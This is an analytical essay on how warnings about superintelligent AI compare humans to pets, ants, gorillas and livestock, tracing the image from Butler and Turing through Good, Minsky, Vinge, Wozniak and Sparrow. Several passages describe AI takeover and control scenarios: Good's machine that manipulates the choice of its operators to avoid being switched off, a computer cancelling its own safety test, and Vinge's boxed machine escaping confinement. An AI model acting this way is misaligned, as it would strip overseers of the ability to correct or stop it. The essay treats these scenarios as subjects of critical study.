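# Humans as ants, gorillas, pets and livestock: the animal comparison in warnings about superintelligent AI

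## What does it mean to compare humans under superintelligence to animals?

In debates about artificial intelligence, an animal comparison is any statement that humans would be to a superintelligent machine what some animal is to humans. The novelist Samuel Butler made one in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. The mathematician Alan Turing made another on BBC radio in 1951, in a talk that his archive lists as *Can digital computers think?* Over the past decade or so, such comparisons have become a common way to explain why advanced AI might be dangerous.

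Each animal comparison implies a different future for humans. A pet dog is housed, fed and taken to the vet, but has no say in where the family moves or whether it will ever have puppies, so comparing humans to pets implies dependence and perhaps comfort. Comparing them to ants implies that they will die because of a decision in which nobody considered them, as when a builder with nothing against ants destroys an anthill while laying foundations. Entis reports in *The Future of AI Is 'Scary and Very Bad for People'* that Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, raised both possibilities in a single newspaper interview in March 2015, saying that humans might end up as family pets or as ants underfoot.

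### Superintelligence, alignment and existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Menezes, 2016, *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*). Some definitions are weaker, such as the one in the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, which requires only that a system outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A machine that beat every human at those tasks by a small margin would meet the weaker definition without being nearly as far above humans as humans are above ants, so the ant comparison assumes a much larger gap than that definition requires.

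Alignment means making a machine's goals fit human ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Those humans may be the developers, the users or society as a whole, and these groups can want different things.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk* defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently destroy most of its potential for a good future. Under the second part of this definition, a future in which humans lived like pets, comfortable but never again able to decide anything important, might count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

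### How an analogy works

An analogy compares an unfamiliar case, the target, to a familiar one, the source. In an animal comparison, the source is the relationship between humans and some animal, and the target is the relationship between machines and humans. Humans appear in both, as the strong party in the source and the weak party in the target.

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner separated attributes, which describe one thing, such as being large, from relations, which hold between two or more things, such as colliding. People who hear that an atom is like the solar system keep the relations and drop the attributes. They conclude that electrons revolve around the nucleus as planets revolve around the sun, not that the nucleus is yellow. When the poet A. E. Housman said he could no more define poetry than a terrier can define a rat, he was not calling himself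 a terrier. Similarly, a speaker who says that humans would be ants to a superintelligence is comparing its relation to us with our relation to ants, and makes no claim about legs, size or worth. A listener who hears an insult has matched the attributes instead of the relation.

People also leave out some relations. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, yet when people compare the solar system to an atom, they carry over the difference in mass but not the difference in heat. Gentner explains that mass, attraction, distance and orbit form a connected system, in which changing one part changes the others, and that temperature is not part of it. Gentner calls this preference for connected relations, especially causal ones, the systematicity principle.

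The principle explains why the choice of animal matters so much. In Gentner's notation the anthill comes out roughly like this:

CAUSE {AND [MORE POWERFUL THAN (builder, ants), GIVES NO WEIGHT TO (builder, ants), WANTS (builder, site)], DESTROYS (builder, anthill)}

Put "machine" for "builder" and "humans" for "ants", and the result is the warning. The dog has a different structure:

CAUSE {AND [MORE POWERFUL THAN (owner, dog), FOND OF (owner, dog)], KEEPS (owner, dog)}

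The opening relation is the same in both. Everything after it differs, and so does the outcome.

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, lists among the settled findings that people map an analogy more easily when the things that correspond look alike, and less easily when things that do not correspond look alike. Animal comparisons are an extreme case of the second kind, because humans appear on both sides in different roles. The humans in the source correspond to the machines in the target, and the animals correspond to humanity. A listener has to identify with the ants instead of the builder.

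A disanalogy is a difference between the two cases being compared that matters to the conclusion. Most differences, such as ants having six legs and humans two, do not matter. But humans design machines, whereas ants did not design human builders. This matters to any conclusion about what goals a machine will have, because a designer has at least some chance of influencing them.

Whether an analogy is good depends on whether the shared features are relevant to the feature being inferred, not on the number of likenesses and differences. *The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, share all their formal properties: each holds between a thing and itself, holds in both directions, and, if it links A to B and B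 to C, also links A to C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too, because the shared properties have nothing to do with gathering.

### Illustration and argument

Speakers use animal comparisons in two ways, and often don't make clear which they intend. One is as illustration. Someone who already has reasons to think that a machine with the wrong goals would harm humans as a side effect might mention the anthill to help an audience picture it. Those reasons don't depend on the comparison, so pointing out that humans are not ants doesn't weaken them.

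The other use of the comparison is as an argument, with the animals as evidence. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes the form of such arguments. If the source resembles the target in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, then the target probably has that feature or a similar one. With gorillas, the known resemblance is a large difference in intelligence, and the further feature is that their survival now depends on human choices. The conclusion is that human survival would come to depend on a machine's choices. In this use, a relevant difference between the two cases seriously weakens the argument, because the gorillas are its only evidence.

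How well an argument of this form supports its conclusion depends partly on how much the conclusion claims. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and spin, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might be inhabited. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found this suggestive because the conclusion was so modest. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew almost nothing about the other conditions for life on those planets. Someone who hears that superintelligence would treat humans as humans treat gorillas could react in either way. Fairly loose similarities can be enough reason to take the possibility seriously, but a forecast needs far more support. Gentner describes the usual check as making sure that the inference does not contradict what is known about the target, which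 is hard to do for a machine that nobody has built.

### Five relations

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) mentioned human extinction, then told readers who wanted to imagine something worse to "think of the different ways we relate to animals". Most of the comparisons people have made fall under five of those ways.

A pet lives where its owner decides, and the owner looks after it because they like having it there. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that machines might keep humans as pets if humans were lucky.

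Humans *displaced* gorillas by taking over land and resources, without any plan to replace the species, and the survival of the remaining gorillas now depends on human decisions. Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell both use gorillas in their comparisons.

Ants are *disregarded*. A builder who destroys an anthill neither likes nor dislikes the ants, and would spare them if it were no trouble, but doesn't think to do so. The physicist Stephen Hawking used a version of this image.

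Livestock are kept for their usefulness. A farmer feeds and shelters a cow for its milk or meat, so the care lasts as long as the cow is useful. In his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler named cattle and sheep along with horses and dogs because he supposed that machines would need humans to feed and repair them. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, he returned to the horse and the dog.

The last relation is being *outclassed in understanding*. A chimpanzee can watch a vet load a dart gun every year of its life and never learn what a sedative is. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the blogger Tim Urban placed animals, humans and future machines on one rising scale, which Urban drew as a staircase. They used it to suggest that humans might understand a superintelligence as little as the chimpanzee understands the vet.

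A horse can be both kept and used, and a speaker may slide from one relation to another within a sentence. (Other writers turn the whole image around and make the AI the animal, to be tamed or raised.)

### Power and motive

Two of these five relations, the gorilla and the staircase, are claims about power, meaning what a machine could do and what humans could not prevent. In the gorilla comparison, the fate of the weaker species depends on the stronger one. This does not settle what the stronger species will do. Humans have both cut down gorillas' forests and paid guards to protect them. The staircase describes a gap in understanding and also leaves open what the machine on the upper step is trying to achieve.

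In the comparisons to pets, livestock and ants, a superintelligence is assumed to have power over humans, and the choice of animal indicates its motive. It would be fond of humans as an owner is fond of a dog, need them as a farmer needs a cow, or have no feelings about them, as a builder has none about ants.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also separates power from motive in its account of how humans could lose control of AI. A system would need both capabilities that could undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way. Evaluators are testing power when they check whether a model can pass the identity checks needed to rent servers, and so run copies of itself. For evidence about motive, the report describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went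 to the old spot. The agent had almost no power, but it had learned a goal that its makers did not intend. This is a small piece of evidence that training can produce the wrong motive, but it doesn't support the gorilla comparison, which is about power. Similarly, a model's success at renting servers would not support the anthill comparison, which is about motive.

The report also says that for the system to do harm, people must deploy it with access to important infrastructure and permission to act. The animal comparisons leave out this condition, since gorillas never got to decide which parts of the forest humans could enter.

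People who warn about AI argue along both lines. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, found 14 chains of argument, from 12 speakers, in which a superintelligence eliminates humans because its goals have no place for them. It found another 6 chains, from 4 speakers, that start from the intelligence gap and conclude that humans could not control, negotiate with or contest a far more capable machine. This second line ends with humanity exposed to manipulation and abuse, but it needs a further premise about the machine's goals to show that the abuse would actually happen.

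Some authors try to derive that premise from the intelligence gap itself. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) suggests that superintelligent beings may be more indifferent to humans the wider that gap is. Snyder (2015) reports in *Apple's co-founder* that by June 2015 Wozniak had stopped worrying and expected humans to live rather like dogs, because he thought machines that clever would know they had to preserve nature, humans included. These two inferences from great intelligence reach opposite conclusions, and neither comes with much reason to prefer it.

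*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to reject the optimistic view that machines far more intelligent than humans would treat us well because of that intelligence. The thesis holds, roughly, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If it is right, it also undercuts the pessimistic view that such a large gap in intelligence would make machines indifferent to us. An argument for indifference would have to rest on how machines acquire their goals, not on the size of the gap.

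Intelligence does not reliably predict power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) says that in the background of much of the worry about AI is the thought that building agents much more intelligent than humans warrants caution, but notes that this thought might mislead. Humans owe their dominance partly to culture, technology and trade, and a single human without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The paper replies that non-human agents could also form groups and build technology. That may well be true of advanced AI, but it is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

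### Timeline of animal comparisons

| Year | Speaker | Animal | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Samuel Butler | Horse, dog, cattle, sheep | Letter to The Press, Christchurch |
| 1872 | Samuel Butler | Horse, dog, "beasts of the field" | *Erewhon*, novel |
| 1951 | Alan Turing | Pig, rat | Talk on the BBC Third Programme |
| 1970 | Marvin Minsky (as quoted) | Pets | *Life* magazine |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge | Rabbit, robin, chimpanzee | VISION-21 Symposium |
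| 2008 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Mouse, chimpanzee | *Overcoming Bias*, blog |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom | Gorilla | *Superintelligence*, book |
| 2015 | Tim Urban | Chimpanzee, ant | *Wait But Why*, blog |
| 2015 | Steve Wozniak | Pets, ants | *The Australian Financial Review* |
| 2015 | Elon Musk | Labrador | Interview with Neil deGrasse Tyson |
| 2015 | Steve Wozniak | Dog | Freescale Technology Forum, Austin |
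| 2015 | Stephen Hawking | Ants | Question-and-answer session on Reddit |
| 2018 | Elon Musk | Ants | *Do You Trust This Computer?*, documentary |
| 2019 | Stuart Russell | Gorilla | *Human Compatible*, book |
| 2025 | Geoffrey Hinton | Chicken | *The Diary of a CEO*, podcast |

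## Who first imagined humans as the animals of intelligent machines?

The earliest well-known version of the comparison came from Samuel Butler. After leaving Cambridge, he decided against following his father into the clergy and sailed in 1859 for New Zealand, where he farmed sheep about 90 miles from Christchurch. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines that reproduce, places him among several readers of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* who applied evolution to machines. Darwin's American colleague Asa Gray had done so in 1860 to explain natural selection, writing that if boats could have young, their small improvements would pass down as variations do in cattle. Butler asked what would happen to people if machines evolved.

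### Butler's kind machines

Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in The Press on 13 June 1863 as a letter signed "Cellarius", and was reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). Butler begins by arguing that machinery had advanced from the lever to the engines of the steamship Great Eastern much faster than plants or animals had ever changed. He treats machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. Each improvement gives machines more power to regulate themselves, and he supposes that this power will be to them what intellect has been to humans. He concludes that humans are building their own successors and will become the inferior race.

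At that point, Butler writes, man will be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expects people to live better as domestic animals than they do in their present "wild state". He reasons that people on the whole treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep kindly, and give them whatever experience shows to be best for them. Butler, a sheep farmer, even holds that eating meat has added to the animals' happiness. People also depend on these animals. If every animal in Great Britain died and foreign trade stopped, a great many humans would die too. Machines would not eat us, and they would have good reason to be kind because they would depend on humans at least as heavily, for fuel, for repairs and above all for the making of new machines.

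Butler expects machines to treat people well because they need people, so his argument holds only while that need lasts. He sees the difficulty. Machines depend on people to reproduce, he says, until they develop reproductive organs of their own, and people are busy giving them some, since nothing would please our "infatuated race" more than "a fertile union between two steam engines". Machines already help to make other machines, so every advance in automatic manufacture weakens the one reason Butler has given for expecting good treatment.

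But Butler then calls for "war to the death" to be proclaimed at once and every machine destroyed. If anyone replies that this is impossible, he says, that proves the servitude has already begun. He never withdraws his claim that the machines would treat humans kindly. He objects that humans would be slaves and would put up with it, and that objection would stand even if the machines were perfect masters.

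### How far was Butler joking?

Many later readers have taken the letter at face value. A writer in the Taipei Times (2023) credited Butler with anticipating virtually all of today's anxieties about AI running amok. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline posted on the forum Less Wrong, lists the letter first and describes it as warning that machine intelligence could threaten humanity's existence and recommending that we give machines up. But the timeline's quotation skips from the "inferior race" to the machines' supremacy and then to the call for war. It leaves out the horse, the dog and the whole argument that people would be better off, which makes the letter seem far grimmer than it is.

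In *Erewhon* (1872), Butler wrote of putting an immediate stop to mechanical progress. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, however, says in *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) that he was, "of course", ridiculing opponents of the machine age.

The letter is partly comic. Butler admires a pocket watch as a "little animal", regrets that courtship between engines is still a remote prospect, and ends by offering the subject free of charge to the Philosophical Society. Two years later he contradicted the letter in the same newspaper, writing in a different persona. *Lucubratio Ebria*, roughly "drunken night-thoughts", opens with a glass of late-evening whisky and goes on to say that "a previous correspondent", who was Butler himself, had been mistaken to "animalise" the machines and to expect their triumph. Machines, he now argued, are extra limbs that humans have added to their own bodies. An umbrella is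 one of these limbs, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. If that is right, the animal comparison fails, because machines are not separate creatures that could keep humans as horses or dogs.

Butler was only posing as drunk in the piece, which The Press printed in July 1865. He told a correspondent that he had deliberated over almost every sentence and had written it "upon tea, not upon whiskey".

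Butler then returned to the idea of machines as rivals. He published a longer essay, *The Mechanical Creation*, in London in 1865, and gave the argument its fullest form in *Erewhon*, whose narrator visits an invented country and reads its *Book of the Machines*. *Babbage Meets Darwin* identifies two changes from the 1863 letter. First, Butler puts less weight on machines' inability to breed. He points out that most machines are made with the help of other machines, and that a machine need not copy itself single-handed to count as reproducing, any more than a flower that needs a bee. Second, in the letter humans and machines served each other and the humans improved, but in *Erewhon* the machines live off people's preference for material over spiritual interests. They also make the strong and the weak so nearly equal in power that nothing keeps the human body from degenerating.

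Commentators disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin or criticise him. It is hard to believe he wanted anyone to smash every machine in Canterbury, but he worked on the question behind the joke for nine years and gave at least two incompatible answers, which suggests that he took it seriously.

The novelist George Eliot expressed the same fear in 1879 without comparing humans to animals. She imagined machines that could supply, repair and reproduce themselves, while humans grew "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" and finally died out. Butler suspected her of copying from *Erewhon*, though she knew Darwin's work well enough to have come up with the idea herself.

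### Turing's pig and rat

*Erewhon* was a favourite of the young Alan Turing, according to his mother. The British press had been alarmed about thinking machines for several years by the time he spoke about them on the radio. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2018) collects some of the coverage. Newspapers predicted that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". One newspaper found a pilot model of a computer Turing had designed nearly as frightening as the atom bomb.

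Turing's talk was broadcast on 15 May 1951 and again on 3 July, as the second in a series of five by pioneers of computing. In it, he mainly defended the view that a digital computer could reasonably be described as a brain. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* describes the station, the BBC's Third Programme, as one that demanded listeners' full attention. Turing's broadcasts survive only as transcripts, so people who debate what he meant cannot check his tone of voice.

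Alan Turing considered what would happen if a machine came to think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep it under control, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, he said they would as a species feel "greatly humbled". He saw a "similar danger and humiliation" in the possibility that "we might be superseded by the pig or the rat".

Butler's horse stands for humanity, whereas Turing's pig stands for the machine, a creature now beneath us that might one day overtake us. Turing did not say how humans would fare afterwards. A listener could infer that from how people treat pigs and rats, but the comparison itself is about being surpassed.

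An Oxford University Press blog post and Proudfoot both interpret Turing's words as mockery of the people who were frightened. The post argues that Turing cited *Erewhon*, a satire, to signal that his own words were ironic. But he cited it in a different talk of about the same date, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*. There he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, in the way mentioned in *Erewhon*. The post joins sentences from the two talks as though they were one passage. It also reports that Turing called the prospect "remote", but his full phrase was "remote but not astronomically remote", and he added that it was certainly something that could give us anxiety. Proudfoot quotes the longer phrase and grants that Turing's humour had "a serious edge".

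People who read Turing as a prophet also shorten his sentence about machines taking control. lukeprog lists it as an early argument that a takeover could be rapid. Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* prints it beside the nephew's view that nobody could switch off a system spread across many networks. Both versions end at "take control" and omit the reference to Butler's novel, the only hint in the sentence that Turing might have been writing playfully.

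The rest of the broadcast strongly suggests that Turing did not only want to make the fear look silly, because he explained why machines were a more pressing danger than pigs or rats. The animals worry no one, he said, because they have lived beside people for so long without becoming much more intelligent that if they ever did overtake us, we should expect it to take several million years. The danger from machines was much closer, and if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

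In a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing listed an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power as the first objection to the idea of intelligent machinery. He found it as much among intellectuals as among other people, since intellectuals had more to lose, and he remarked that being superseded by another animal species would be almost as disagreeable as being surpassed by machines. He dismissed the objection as purely emotional. The 1951 joke seems to be aimed at the same wounded pride, and it does not rule out the possibility of being overtaken.

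### Good's docile machine and the human preserve

During the war, Turing had discussed intelligent machines with the statistician I. J. Good, a fellow codebreaker at Bletchley Park. In 1965 Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the paper that most later warnings go back to. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

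No animal appears in the passage. "Docile" is a word that people use mostly of animals, but Good applies it to the machine.

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat notes that people who quote the passage usually drop the condition. One online collection of Good's sayings, for example, ends the sentence at "need ever make", which makes the claim unconditional. Good himself repeated the "last invention" line without the condition elsewhere in the paper. The condition is also odd. People are supposed to learn from the machine how to control it, so it would have to be cooperative before anyone knew how to make it so. Barrat reads this as an admission that humans would not work out the method for themselves.

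Accounts of the paper also usually omit its opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He wanted it built because, in Barrat's account, he thought humanity had too many complex problems, including the nuclear arms race, to survive without better thinking than its own.

In May 1964, a year before the paper came out, Good gave a talk called "The Human Preserve" at a symposium on extraterrestrial life held jointly by the Institute of Biology and the British Interplanetary Society. He supposed that beings he called the Chief Entities govern the galaxy as something like a zoo, and that without them intelligent machines would have taken it over long ago. He reworked the idea several times over the next sixteen years. *The Chief Entities* (Good, 1980) presents a version revised from a 1969 article, so some of its details may not come from the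 original talk.

Good reasoned that a civilisation a hundred million years ahead of ours would have invented the ultraintelligent machine about a hundred million years ago. Even if very few such civilisations survived, one would be enough to have colonised the galaxy. The galaxy's rulers might by now be living beings, machines or a mixture, which he called "biomachines". He suggested that they may keep quiet because we are part of the galactic zoo and "good material for doctoral theses", and contact would spoil their statistics. He thought we shouldn't complain, because it is better "to live on a preserve than in a jungle". In his view, the keepers would have to show themselves soon after humans built an ultraintelligent machine, since we might otherwise become "obstreperous".

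Good imagined humans as animals kept by beings that might be machines, but any such machines would have been built by aliens, and he offered the idea as speculation, not as a warning. His main evidence that the keepers are peaceful is that they have not annihilated us, which is weak evidence because the same would be true if there were no keepers. In the same article, he also imagined humans as the keepers. If explorers found robots on the far side of the moon and thought them a danger to human colonies, Good wrote, the explorers would be tempted to destroy most of the robots and hold a few in captivity for research. They would do this with an easier conscience if they believed that the robots could not feel. *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), published in the astronomy journal *Icarus*, later used the idea of a zoo to explain why no aliens have made contact.

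Good wrote more darkly about human-made machines in other papers, which lukeprog excerpts. In 1959 he wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he discussed the off switch that Turing had mentioned. He suggested that a machine that wished to stay on could recommend who should be appointed as its operators, choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its critics ridiculed and, if necessary, locked up. Good concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of machines as carefully as that of politicians.

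### What *Life* printed

The best-known comparison of humans to pets in this history comes from a 1970 feature in *Life* by Brad Darrach. *Shaky, the first electronic person* describes a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could push a ramp up to a platform, roll up it and shove a block off the top. Darrach built a story around the robot about where such machines were leading, and for much of it he relied on Marvin Minsky of MIT.

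Darrach quotes Minsky as predicting that within "three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

Minsky's famous remark about pets, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," comes much later, at the end of an argument that people who repeat it seldom mention. Darrach reports that governments and companies will give computers more and more control over the economy and defence, because the computers will be faster and cheaper. Programmers could require a computer to test its important decisions for their value to humans, but a computer able to write its own programs could presumably write one that cancelled the test. People couldn't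 simply unplug it, either. Minsky compares switching off a system that runs a country's economy to cutting off the country's food supply, and adds that the Russians would take advantage. If computers did get control, he says, people might never get it back, and would survive only at the machines' "sufferance".

In context, being a pet is the best outcome in a range that includes extinction. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert were concerned first with control and second with how the machines would treat people. They argued that somebody had to solve the problem of control before computers took charge of anything society could not do without.

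Darrach's wording may not be reliable, because he was careless in places. He credits the theory of computation to "a mathematician named Ronald Turing", meaning Alan Turing, and misspells the name of the robot Shakey. He also gives the robot an "ego", and at one point realises that it is "thinking the same thing I am thinking". The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, in which Papert explains that a computer needs a page of instructions to grasp that Mary, who had a little lamb, did not have it for lunch. Darrach felt that he had been "taken in by a clever piece of science fiction", and when he asked other researchers, many of them told him to allow fifteen years.

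None of this proves that Darrach misquoted anyone, since getting a person's first name wrong is a different kind of mistake from inventing a quotation. The remark about pets fits Minsky's other warnings in the article, including one to the Pentagon officials who were paying for the research, but this is weak evidence that he said it because Darrach supplied all of those warnings too. Minsky reportedly complained later that *Life* had misquoted him, at least about the three to eight years. It is unclear whether he also denied making the remark about pets. It is therefore safer to credit the line to Minsky as quoted in *Life* than to Minsky directly.

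### Vinge's rabbits

In March 1993, Vernor Vinge presented his paper on the Singularity at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre. The Singularity was his name for the point at which machines more intelligent than humans start to set the pace of events. He quoted Good's paragraph, including the word "docile", and replied that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In Vinge's view, a machine of this kind would no more be a tool for humans than humans are tools for rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

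This is a fair comment on the 1965 paragraph, but it is harsh on Good himself, given what he wrote in 1959 and 1970.

Butler's horse and Minsky's pet illustrate how machines would treat people. Vinge uses the rabbit to make a point about control, that no rabbit has ever got a human to work for it. Good's whole hope was that people could use the machine, but Vinge denies that the less intelligent party ever gets to use the more intelligent one. Butler and Minsky had also described a loss of control, Butler as servitude and Minsky in his remark about sufferance, but both, unlike Vinge, offered some comfort by picturing humans being looked after.

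Vinge's comparison with rabbits proves little by itself, since rabbits did not design humans, but his case depends mostly on other arguments. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He says the prisoner would find a way out over some years of the prisoner's own time. He also considers building rules into the machine's mind, but argues that any rules strict enough to work would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, so competition between humans would favour the dangerous version. The first argument depends only on a difference in speed, and the second on competition between companies and armies, so neither relies on the comparison with rabbits.

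Vinge also concedes the most important difference between humans and the animals they are compared to: "We are the initiators". He writes that we have some freedom to set the starting conditions, though it may be hard to tell which ones to choose. He also thinks a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one that evolved by "fang and talon".

The best outcome he can picture for people who stay as they are is kind treatment, perhaps with the appearance of being "masters of godlike slaves". The machines would carry out their orders, but these people would have about as much real authority as a cat has over an owner who opens the door for it.

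## Would life as a machine's pet be a bad outcome?

People have used the pet comparison both to comfort and to warn, and Steve Wozniak has done both. In 2011 he told a business congress on Australia's Gold Coast that humans would become "the dogs of the house". 9to5Mac reported that he looked forward to "the easy life" but also said people were making themselves "less meaningful, less relevant". In March 2015 he warned of this possibility, but by June he welcomed it. He told the Freescale Technology Forum in Austin that we want to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time", according to ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*. He had started feeding his own dog fillet steak and chicken every night, on the principle of "do unto others".

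Wozniak gave several reasons for expecting good treatment, and they lead to different predictions. He said the machines would realise that they needed us, which is Butler's reason and holds only as long as the need lasts. He also cited the need to preserve nature, which machines could meet by keeping a few thousand people in a reserve. Snyder reports that Wozniak also thought robots would help us because we were the "gods originally", which assumes that machines would feel something like gratitude. Most people keep a dog because they like having it around, but none of these reasons explains why a machine would like having us around. Wozniak was at least partly joking. HotHardware's *Woz Thinks AI Will Become Smarter Than Humans, Keep Us As Pets* shows that just before the line about the family pet, he remarked that if the technology turned on us, "it would surprise us".

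Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made his best-known pet comparison on the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's radio show in March 2015. According to the transcript of StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, he said "we will be like a pet Labrador if we're lucky". The words "if we're lucky" echo Minsky, and journalists tended to drop them. Snyder, for example, presented Musk's best case as his forecast by reporting a warning that robots would treat humans like "pet Labradors".

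In June 2016, at the Code Conference near Los Angeles, Musk compared humans to a different animal. The Journal's *Tech billionaire believes robots will reduce us* quotes him as saying that humans would be so far below the machines in intelligence that they would be like a house cat, and that this was the "benign scenario". He didn't love the idea, and ScienceAlert's *Elon Musk says we're going to need brain implants to compete* reports that his remedy was to add an "AI layer" to the human brain. Musk saw this future as a reason to make humans more capable, although Wozniak, who expected much the same future, found it a reason to relax.

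Listeners can react to the pet comparison in different ways. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, once imagined a time when humans would be to robots "what dogs are to humans". TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* presents this as a warning, but the quoted words don't show whether Shannon minded.

### Domestic animals with human owners

A much darker version reached a wide audience in April 2000, when *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) quotes at length a passage he found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He discovered only when he turned the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy calls Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally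 insane, but says he saw some merit in the reasoning of this passage.

Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people can, and considers two cases. In one, the machines make their own decisions. He declines to guess what they would do, but says humanity would be at their mercy. He expects people to hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, without the machines seizing power or people deliberately surrendering it. Eventually society would be so complicated that switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

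In the other case, a tiny human elite keeps control and no longer needs anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might kill everyone else, and a humane one might lower the birth rate until the rest died out. A soft-hearted elite would meet everybody's physical needs, supply wholesome hobbies and treat anyone who was dissatisfied. Since life would have no purpose, the elite would also have to engineer people not to want power over their own lives. Such people might be happy, Kaczynski writes, but they would not be free, and they would have "the status of domestic animals".

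The keepers in that sentence are human, so the passage is a poor example of people imagining themselves as the pets of machines, though it is easy to mistake for one. It does distinguish being well looked after from being free, which Wozniak conflated.

### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues against becoming a machine's pet in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, on the grounds that humans would be unfree even if the machine were kind to them.

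On one common view of freedom, called negative liberty, you are free as long as nobody stops you from doing what you want. Sparrow prefers the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican view, on which you are free only if nobody is *able* to stop you at will. In Pettit's terms, someone dominates you to the extent that they can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that you are in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if it depends only on the other party's judgement and nothing forces them to respect your interests as you see them. A speed limit interferes with drivers, but in a working democracy it doesn't dominate them, because they can challenge it and vote out the people who passed it. A dog with the run of the house is still dominated, because its owner can shut a door at any time.

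In a reply to Sparrow, Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets the argument out in steps, which come to this:

1. Humans should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If they should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist, because it could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
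4. So humans should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Most of the dispute is about whether a *friendly* machine's interference would be arbitrary. Sparrow argues that it would be, even if the machine interfered only for our own good, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. It would not be enough for the machine to ask people what they want and then carry it out, as a good civil service would. Sparrow says power has to be "hostage to reason", meaning that people must be able to demand a justification and, if they don't accept it, stop whoever holds the power. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit it, so humans would have no such power over it.

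Sparrow argues that a machine would dominate humans even if engineers could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone, because it could still harm people if it wanted to. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He says that only a machine that could not act against humans would leave them free, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Permanently locking in the machine's motives would also lock in any mistake it had made about what human interests are.

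Sparrow also borrows a practical test of freedom from Pettit: whether people can look each other in the eye. Free citizens can, because none has to flatter another to stay safe. Pets work to please the people who feed them. Sparrow expects that humans would do the same for a machine, even a friendly one, and would find it harder to make plans while worrying about how it might respond.

Step 3 assumes that humans could not stop the machine. If they kept a working off switch, a superintelligence would not dominate them in Pettit's sense, however much smarter it was. The argument works equally well against Kaczynski's elite. If a company or a government had unchecked control of an obedient superintelligence, everyone else would be in the dog's position, with that company or government as the owner.

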